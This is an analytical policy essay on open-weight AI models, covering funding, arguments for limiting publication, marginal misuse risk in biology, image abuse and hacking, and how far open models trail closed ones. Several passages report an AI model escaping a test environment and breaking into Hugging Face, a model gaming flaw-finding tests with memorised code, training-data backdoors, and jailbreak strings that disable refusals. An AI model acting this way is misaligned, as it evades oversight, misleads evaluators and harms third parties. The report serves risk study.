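### What the weights leave out

Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, which limits the scrutiny that Mozilla's signatories hoped openness would bring. Outsiders can test such a model but may be unable to explain what they find. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet, even if they were irrelevant to the task. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites this finding, along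 with research showing that 250 doctored documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a language model. Someone who has only the weights may never find the trigger phrase.

This limits the benefit of open weights but doesn't eliminate it, since CrowdStrike did find the pattern and users of a closed model have even less to examine. Still, the comparison with open-source software is weaker than the 2026 letter suggests, because a programmer can read source code line by line and correct a faulty instruction, while nobody can yet read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Tan and colleagues also note that developers make some decisions affecting safety when they select data, long before they publish anything.

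Computing power is the other missing part. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker have argued since 2023 that openness alone will not make AI democratic, because a few companies control the resources needed to build and run large models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on their work and describes nominally open models whose data, computing and documentation remain closed. It argues that whoever controls the computing also decides what gets built and tested.

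The argument is stronger for building models than for using them. A small firm with no AI chips can rent access to K3 from a host, but it can't train a rival, and adapting an existing model is still uncommon. In the Menlo survey, only 10% of AI developers trained existing models further, up from 6% a year earlier, and 91% of that group relied on outside partners. Closed companies also have the advantage of learning from their customers' questions and corrections. With an open model, this information is scattered among hosts and users, and the developer may see little of it.

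### Who pays for a free model?

Economists expect markets to produce too little of a public good, because people who can have it for free have little reason to pay for it. Volunteers and sponsors have partly solved this problem for software, but large AI models cost far more to create. Taboga cites an estimate that the computing to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $170 million. He describes today's open models as products that companies publish for strategic reasons, "not a volunteer commons."

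Meta was the most prominent of these companies from 2023, and it could give its models away because it earns its money from advertising. In a July 2024 essay defending open-source AI, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models wasn't its business. A year later, in an essay on more powerful future systems, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Tan and colleagues warn that companies like Meta can stop releasing models or tighten their licences whenever they like. People who depend on such a company have a free copy of its current model, but they have no right to future ones.

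Chinese companies have largely taken Meta's place. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. In the Menlo survey, 89% of American companies' spending on open models went to Chinese models and 7% went to Llama.

These companies have commercial reasons to publish their models. Zixuan Li, director of product at Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has said that openness is necessary for now "for people to use our models" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). A little-known company can win foreign customers' trust by publishing its models and then sell them a service. Competition also pushes reluctant companies to follow. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models before the company published its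 Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

The Chinese government benefits as well. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models help Chinese factories and logistics firms adopt AI cheaply, which reinforces the country's lead in manufacturing. State-backed funds and vouchers for computing time lower some developers' costs, although Taboga cautions against treating any one model's low price as simply a subsidy. Neither motive guarantees future releases. Li was describing the present, and Uren reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions that could cover open models.

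Some developers are looking for ways to charge the largest users. Tan and colleagues mention lighthouses, a traditional example of a public good, which some countries have funded by charging ships when they reach port. The K3 licence works similarly, since large hosting businesses must reach an agreement with Moonshot while a researcher can use the model for free. This may be a workable compromise, though each such condition makes the model a little less public.

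Tan and colleagues would rather have governments pay for running and adapting models as well as training them, and have public institutions host the models and take responsibility for them. But in Europe, national projects divided a limited supply of public computing so finely that none had enough to build a frontier model, though they did produce useful models for particular languages. European funders have since put more effort into shared multilingual models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that public funders make renewal depend on regular evidence of who uses a system, what it costs and whether it has caused harm, instead of certifying it once as a public good.

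The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a trade that would need less public money. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk assessment. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to anyone trying to copy the laboratories' best work. The institute believes some models would meet all three conditions, but concedes that the range may be narrow.

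## The case for limits on publishing the most capable models

Even the Manhattan Institute's plan for more open American models would hold back any that failed a risk assessment. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the fullest case for holding some models back in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (September 2023). They called a model "open-source" if anyone could download its weights for free. They thought publishing models had so far brought substantial net benefits, and they did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous. But they expected that some models would soon be able to help non-experts make biological weapons or let criminals attack power grids, and they argued that developers should not publish those models, at least at first.

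### No way to recall a model

After publishing a model, a developer can neither recall it nor make anyone install a corrected version. Seger and colleagues explain that many users won't want the correction. Unlike an ordinary software update, which protects the person who installs it, a safety update to a model usually protects other people by removing something the user could do before. Both criminals and people who make nude art with an image generator therefore have a reason to keep the old version.

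A company can publish a model later but can't withdraw one it has already published, so waiting can be worthwhile even when publication would probably do good. Suppose a harmless model would do $100 million of good in each of the five years after it is finished, while a dangerous one would do $2 billion of harm in total. A year of testing would show which kind the company has.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected benefit of publishing now | Expected benefit of testing for a year, then publishing only if safe |
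|---|---|---|
| 10% | $250 million | $360 million |
| 2% | $450 million | $392 million |

With these figures, waiting is better if the chance of danger is above about 5%. Waiting has no value if the tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Delay also loses more of the benefit if most of it comes early, as it may when developers lose interest in a new open model within weeks.

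### Why attackers might gain more than defenders

Publishing ordinary software often helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers can find many of its flaws anyway, and a programmer who learns of one can usually fix it completely and send the fix to users automatically. Seger and colleagues, drawing on work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, gave four reasons to expect the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models become more capable.

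Attackers who hold the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and may be able to train new dangerous abilities into it. Users could switch off Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Published weights also expose weaknesses that attackers would otherwise struggle to find. In 2023 researchers used open models to compute strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the method also worked against the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Repairs are slow and often incomplete, partly because nobody understands the inner workings of a large model well enough to trace many of its faults. A repair may also never reach the products that people have already built on the flawed version.

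Slow repairs are a problem for closed models too, although their developers can restrict access in the meantime. The computed strings are evidence for both sides. Attackers could use them against closed models, but Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that researchers needed open weights to learn how shallow refusals are. Seger and colleagues called their conclusion tentative because the balance varies by model and use, and because defences may improve. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. In 2024 it found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions, but it wanted the government to keep the option of imposing them later.

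### Structured access and staged release

People value open models because they allow outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control over AI. Seger and colleagues argued that developers could provide many of these benefits at lower risk. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model in controlled ways without publishing its weights. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop if something goes wrong. Neither method provides all the benefits of open models.

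| Method | What it offers | What it fails to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Evidence of how people misuse a model before more of them get it | Prompt benefits, or protection from rivals that don't wait |
| Outside testers | Expert attempts to make the model misbehave before release | Independence, if the developer can choose friendly testers |
| Research API | A way for vetted researchers to fine-tune and study a model on the developer's servers | Freedom to run experiments the developer hasn't allowed |
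| Vetted download | A full copy for chosen researchers or companies | Security against a recipient who leaks it |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Many more people looking for problems | Access to the model's internal workings |

The research API has a weakness that Seger and colleagues call "independence by permissions". Academics may do careful work, but the developer decides which questions they can study, and researchers may not know enough about a secret model to ask for the right access. An independent body could decide who gets access and how much. But research into a model's internal workings needs access to nearly all of the model. In 2023, Seger and colleagues considered the loss of this research small because the techniques were still too immature for the largest models, but the loss grows as the techniques improve.

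These methods also don't give anyone a copy that the supplier can't take away. To give more people control, Seger and colleagues suggested citizens' assemblies and democratically chosen oversight boards for AI companies. They noted that publishing a model does little to spread this control, since the company alone usually decides whether to publish. But an oversight board doesn't help a hospital that can't send patient records to someone else's server.

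They ended with five recommendations:

1. Developers and governments should recognise that some models will be too risky to publish, at least initially.
2. Developers should assess the risks before deciding, including what others could do by fine-tuning the model.
3. They should consider less risky ways to achieve the same aims.
4. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on which parts of a model it is safe to release, and when.
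5. Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

They wanted liability to supplement regulation as a means of enforcement. Liability is more flexible and usually less burdensome, but courts apply it after the harm, and it is hard to prove that a developer caused harm that a criminal did. Only regulation can enforce safety measures before the weights are public.

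### From a ban to liability

Proposals for limits differ a great deal, though people often describe anyone who wants them as being against open source. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called for a ban on open-sourcing big models, comparing the practice to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*). *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report that the US State Department commissioned from Jérémie Harris's company Gladstone AI, came close to this. It urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violations, according to TIME. The report gave its authors' views, not the department's.

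Others would wait to publish a model's weights until society's defences are ready. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models itself, set out this position in July 2026. It would let defenders use a model first to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it into protective tools, and vetted researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company would widen access only when the evidence supported it, so some models might never reach the last stage. It hasn't yet decided what evidence would justify each step or how to measure whether society is ready, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is justified.

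A third proposal is to make developers of all models, open or closed, liable for negligence and for any misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, would share some of the liability. David Evan Harris, of the University of California, Berkeley, and formerly of Meta, argued for this in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (2023), while the EU was considering exemptions for open models. Harris, who is not one of the Gladstone authors, set out to find rules for open models and concluded that nearly all the good ones should apply to closed models too, whose developers would find them easier to follow. He also wanted licences and independent audits for models above certain thresholds.

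In practice, some of his rules would have been much harder on open models. He wanted to pause new releases until removing a model's safety features no longer cost much less than training a similar model. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million. One of Harris's students installed a version of Llama 2 without safety features on a laptop in 15 minutes. His suggested thresholds were also low. A training cost above $100,000 would have been enough to put a model in the higher-risk group. To keep a few companies from controlling AI, he proposed public computing facilities where others could build powerful closed models.

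### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

On 27 July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a statement on the open letter, which his company had not signed. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

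Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and he wanted action against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.

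He was also concerned about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as people intend. He proposed mandatory testing for these risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He argued that the tests should establish whether openness adds to the risk, and that nobody should assume the answer in advance. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

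A rule that requires the same safety tests for open and closed models can still affect them differently. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but its safeguards almost always prevent it from doing so. It might pass as a closed service but fail as an open model, because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards. If developers couldn't publish models that failed, the rule would ban the open version without mentioning openness. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that people who propose policies incompatible with open weights tend to describe this effect as collateral damage, not as their aim.

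David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that he still described the company's strategy as regulatory capture meant to eliminate competition from start-ups and open models.

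Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. His proposals are better evidence of his goals than this assurance. He opposed the ban, and his proposed tests would apply to Anthropic too but exempt developers of less capable models, such as start-ups and universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), called the exemption the right structure but did not want AI companies to set the thresholds alone. Anthropic had also endorsed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, with civil penalties, while OpenAI backed a version without them (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

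The exemption only partly answers the charge, because the companies it spares are too far behind to threaten Anthropic. Moonshot, whose K3 came close to the best American models, would have to take the tests, and the measures on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese rivals like it. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make Amodei wrong about the dangers, and the other side had interests too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

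### What the 2026 framework asks developers to do

Some developers of open models also accept that they should hold certain models back. In 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, issued guidelines with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend roughly these steps before a developer publishes a model at or near the frontier:

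1. **Identify the risks.** List the ways publication could lead to misuse or accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of human control, because they found no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse.
2. **Set stricter limits than for a closed model.** Consider where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society could withstand.
3. **Prepare before training.** Filter hazardous material out of the training data, and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
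4. **Test the worst case.** Give testers full access to the weights and have them try to remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harm.
5. **Measure the marginal risk.** Compare the results with what closed models, other open models and existing tools already make possible.
6. **Decide how to release it.** Publish a "green" model with documentation. Restrict or stage access to a "yellow" one while adding protections. Suspend the release of a "red" one.
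7. **Assign responsibility.** Set up internal reviews and audits, and prepare an emergency plan.

Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards in place and 60% once testers have removed them. The higher figure is the relevant one. If another open model already completes 58%, publishing this one adds little risk, but if the best available tool completes only 20%, publishing it adds a lot. Comparing each model only with the last one can be misleading, though, because ten releases that each add 4 percentage points add 40 in total, even if each looked acceptable. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review the accumulated risk from time to time.

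Z.ai followed a similar process with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first. The company then widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

The framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. It has no formula for combining the four considerations in step 2, and the company that wants to publish the model usually chooses its colour rating. A rating of yellow, the middle category, will often mean not publishing the weights yet, because the identity checks and filters that make moderate risks manageable in a closed model don't work once the weights are public.

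### What limits on publication can't do

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent every serious incident. Mishcon de Reya recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some refusals switched off. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open model to analyse the break-in. The incident strengthens the case for testing and supervising closed models, as Amodei and David Evan Harris propose. It also counts against limits that leave defenders with worse tools than attackers. Mishcon de Reya favours graded access with real accountability. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* suggests that some weights might in future go only to verified users, though any of those users could leak them.

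A testing law in one country also won't bind developers elsewhere. If only the United States required tests, an American company might have to withhold a model while a Chinese company published one just as capable, and attackers everywhere could download it. The United States could try to block Chinese models, but Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research".

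Amodei conceded that testing would work only if it were global, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. He thought this might be possible, at least for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too. Harris hoped for agreements between pairs of countries first, and eventually a treaty or an international agency. Z.ai's participation in the framework shows that at least one Chinese developer accepts such tests, but it doesn't oblige Moonshot or anyone else to run them.

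Mishcon de Reya expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, through theft, better open models and states that train their own, so keeping weights closed would only delay this. Helen Toner also doubts that anyone can stop the spread, but she thinks the delay is valuable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. Astral Codex Ten put the gap between the best closed and open models at about six months. That may be long enough to repair many software flaws, but it is far too short to build defences against new viruses, which Amodei says would take years. To protect people from those viruses, governments would have to keep the most capable models unpublished for much longer than the current gap, which they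 could do only if the countries with leading developers agreed.

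## How much open weights add to misuse and to defence

Restricting the publication of a model's weights can prevent only the marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with the weights beyond what they can already do with other tools. This risk varies widely between threats.

### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their method can still produce results unfavourable to open models, as it does in their example of people who alter someone's photograph into a sexual image without consent.

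1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Here it is mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several platforms.
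4. Look for evidence of what open models add. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share the result, people without any skill can use it. A closed service can enforce restrictions on such images, while users of an open model can easily get around them. By early 2024 several real incidents had caused clear harm.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms and the authorities can still act against models tailored for abuse and against the images themselves, though encrypted channels make this harder.
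6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would go on misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk in this case. They judged the marginal risk to be low for a different threat, the automated search for software flaws.

The two cases differ partly in how much a closed developer can do to prevent misuse. It can refuse every request to undress a stranger without turning away a legitimate customer. But a request to find flaws in a program or write a phishing email can look the same whether or not the sender is honest. Controlling access therefore prevents less misuse in the second case, so releasing the weights gives up less protection.

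The answer can also depend on whether an analyst compares an open model with a web search, with older software or with the same model behind an API. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against their six steps, they found six of the seven incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study could still be right, but that on its own it didn't show that open models had made society less safe. By the same reasoning, such a study doesn't show that open models are harmless.

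The method's inventors acknowledged its limits. It estimates risk without weighing that risk against the benefits of publishing, so it can't be used on its own to decide whether to release a model. It also covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### Sexual images, where the harm is documented

Modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that the volume of these images might overwhelm the police.

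The evidence here is stronger than the evidence for most other threats because it concerns real offenders and the tools they use. Bengio and colleagues describe the misuse of AI for intimate images, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. It is fairly clear that offenders prefer open models, but unclear how many more victims there are because of them.

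The marginal risk of the next image model may nevertheless be small. Offenders already have tools that run on a laptop and that nobody can recall, so another model of similar quality would help them little. A model that could do something new, such as produce convincing video of a particular person from a single photograph, would add more risk. A rule on publication would come too late to affect the tools already in circulation.

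### Biological weapons: finding information

The argument about biological weapons began in October 2023, when researchers at MIT studied what a malicious user could learn from open language models about creating a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They concluded that avoiding the spread of model weights appeared necessary to prevent mass harm from highly capable AI. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that the researchers did not check how much of the same information was available on the internet.

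Trials by the research institute RAND and by OpenAI made that check in early 2024. Both compared people who used a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found that the first group was significantly better at finding the information needed for a biological weapon. These results removed much of the support for the MIT recommendation. The models may still have given some help, since a trial can miss a modest effect, and both trials tested models much weaker than today's.

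*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger advantage from AI in work done at a computer. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, some by answering questions and others by writing code, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

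For four of the eight sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who had worked without AI. The novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four. The models alone often scored higher still, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. The advantage from AI could therefore grow as people get more practice with it, even if the models stayed the same.

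### Biological weapons: working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices carry out experiments, which is harder than answering questions about them. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

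| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial provides little evidence about large effects. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 2.6 times the internet group's success rate.

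There were signs that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no help. The models were useful for step-by-step procedures but much less useful for choosing genetic material, where they often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

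The two studies are consistent if practical skill is the main obstacle, as Ng argued in 2023 with his comparison to an Olympic medal. Someone can get excellent advice and still ruin the cells. But the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and the best models had improved rapidly by late 2026. Practical skill may also become less of an obstacle. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, automated laboratories could eventually do the physical work needed to turn digital advice into a real experiment, and experiments that AI systems have already run are early signs of this.

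### Have open models reached the same level?

Both studies relied mainly on closed models, but people can now download models that are probably at least as capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GPT-5.2 is itself months newer than any model available to the participants in the laboratory. An overall score is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but the safety group SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models on biological and hacking tasks specifically, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

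How much an open model adds to misuse depends on what closed models refuse to do. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. An equally capable open model would have added very little for these people.

Bengio and colleagues report that several closed developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If those safeguards work, the marginal risk of an open model rises even if the model itself hasn't changed, because an attacker can no longer get the same help from a closed service. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.

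Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biological tasks, recommends stronger screening by companies that make DNA to order. It also suggests removing the ability to evade such screening from all models, while giving accredited researchers access to some other sensitive abilities. Kapoor and colleagues look for defences like screening in their fifth step. If screening were reliable, it would lower the marginal risk of every open model.

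### Why openness might help defenders more

People most often claim that open models do more good than harm when the threat is hacking. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws in software, and a flaw is useful to an attacker until the program's maker fixes it and users install the fix. They argue that if a defender runs a model on a program's code before an attacker runs the same model on it, the defender removes the flaws that the model would have found for the attacker.

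Defenders have other advantages. They can see their own source code and monitor their own systems, while attackers often work from outside. A single repair can protect millions of users. Defenders with an open model also don't have to rely on suppliers of closed models, who may refuse to help, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

Attackers have advantages too. An attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers also don't need to test their work as carefully, since an attack that fails on some computers may still be worth making. And many defenders are slow to update their systems. A browser maker can send out an update within days, but a small hospital may have equipment that nobody has updated for years, either because the manufacturer no longer supports it or because the hospital can't take it out of use.

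A cheaper model can help both attackers and defenders, so price alone doesn't show which side open weights help more. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), compares the open model GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 on security tasks that both could always solve. At list prices, the average task cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. A hospital and a criminal pay the same price, but the hospital also has to employ someone who can act on the results, while the criminal already has the skills.

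### What happened in 2026

The best evidence that AI models help defenders comes from a closed model. In April Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

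Mozilla was among them. It repaired 271 previously unknown flaws in a single version of its browser, according to Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla had aimed to make attacks on the browser too expensive for all but the richest attackers, but it now wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

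This is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but it doesn't show that open weights do. Mozilla got its advantage because it could use the model and attackers could not. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Between April and August 2026, that assumption held largely because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview closed and chose who could use it.

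An open model then nearly caught up on at least one test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic ran these tests and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in the result. But CAISI also assessed the model in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note.

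The security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 less impressive in longer attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, Irregular asked the model to find flaws planted in open-source programs. Code remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so some of the model's apparent skill at finding flaws may be familiarity with the programs. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code in this way.

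Firefox's code is public, so a security repair is often visible for some time before users receive it as an update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, showed that attackers could exploit this delay. They gave GLM-5.3 such repairs and had it work out which flaws the repairs were meant to close. It produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If a user just visited a web page, the attacker could have read their files and stolen their saved passwords.

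The experiment complicates the case for openness because the more flaws defenders find and repair, the more repairs attackers have to study. Defenders benefit overall only if updates reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Mozilla could shorten the time between repair and update or keep repairs hidden until the update is ready, and either would also help against attackers using closed models. The experiment is incomplete evidence of marginal risk because it shows what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 but not how much harder the same job would be with a closed model that tried to refuse.

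Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because the largest open models are expensive to run and fine-tune. But attackers can rent computing power, and smaller models are improving. In one of the tests that Kumari describes, a small version of GLM-5.3 turned public information about two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, which almost anyone could afford. The work took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and a beginner might have needed much longer.

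### Why recorded attacks say little

All these results for GLM-5.3 come from tests, not from attacks on real victims. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in cyber operations, but the evidence they cite comes from security analyses by AI companies.

Companies that run closed models see mainly what happens on their own services. Attacks with closed models are therefore more likely to come to light, and a count of known incidents would make open models look safer than they are. Casper and colleagues mention open models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These models suggest there is demand for such tools, but they don't show how often the attacks succeed. Casper and colleagues consider the spread and effects of open models hard to trace in general.

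Uncertainty about how often open models are misused doesn't justify assuming that misuse is widespread. Investigators can sometimes recover an attacker's tools after a break-in. If open models were causing a large increase in successful attacks, the number of victims would probably rise too, even if nobody could identify the model used. So far, there is test evidence of what attackers could do with open models but little public evidence of how many are doing it.

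### How far behind are open models?

If defenders get the best closed models first, the value of their head start depends on how soon an open model catches up. Researchers usually measure this lag by checking how much earlier a closed model first matched an open model's score.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, measured how far open models released since May 2024 trailed closed ones. Public rankings change their tests, so he used one fixed version of an index of general ability. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, and after a month without one it had reached 93 days by 3 December. Most leading open models trailed by two to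 six months on release. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 175.

Open models are further behind at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The longer end of AISI's range came from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The simulated networks have no staff defending them, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-defended company.

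Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability also vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla's study of open models put the gap at 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months when the questions are public but eight to ten when they are secret.

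| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware on Mozilla's study, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
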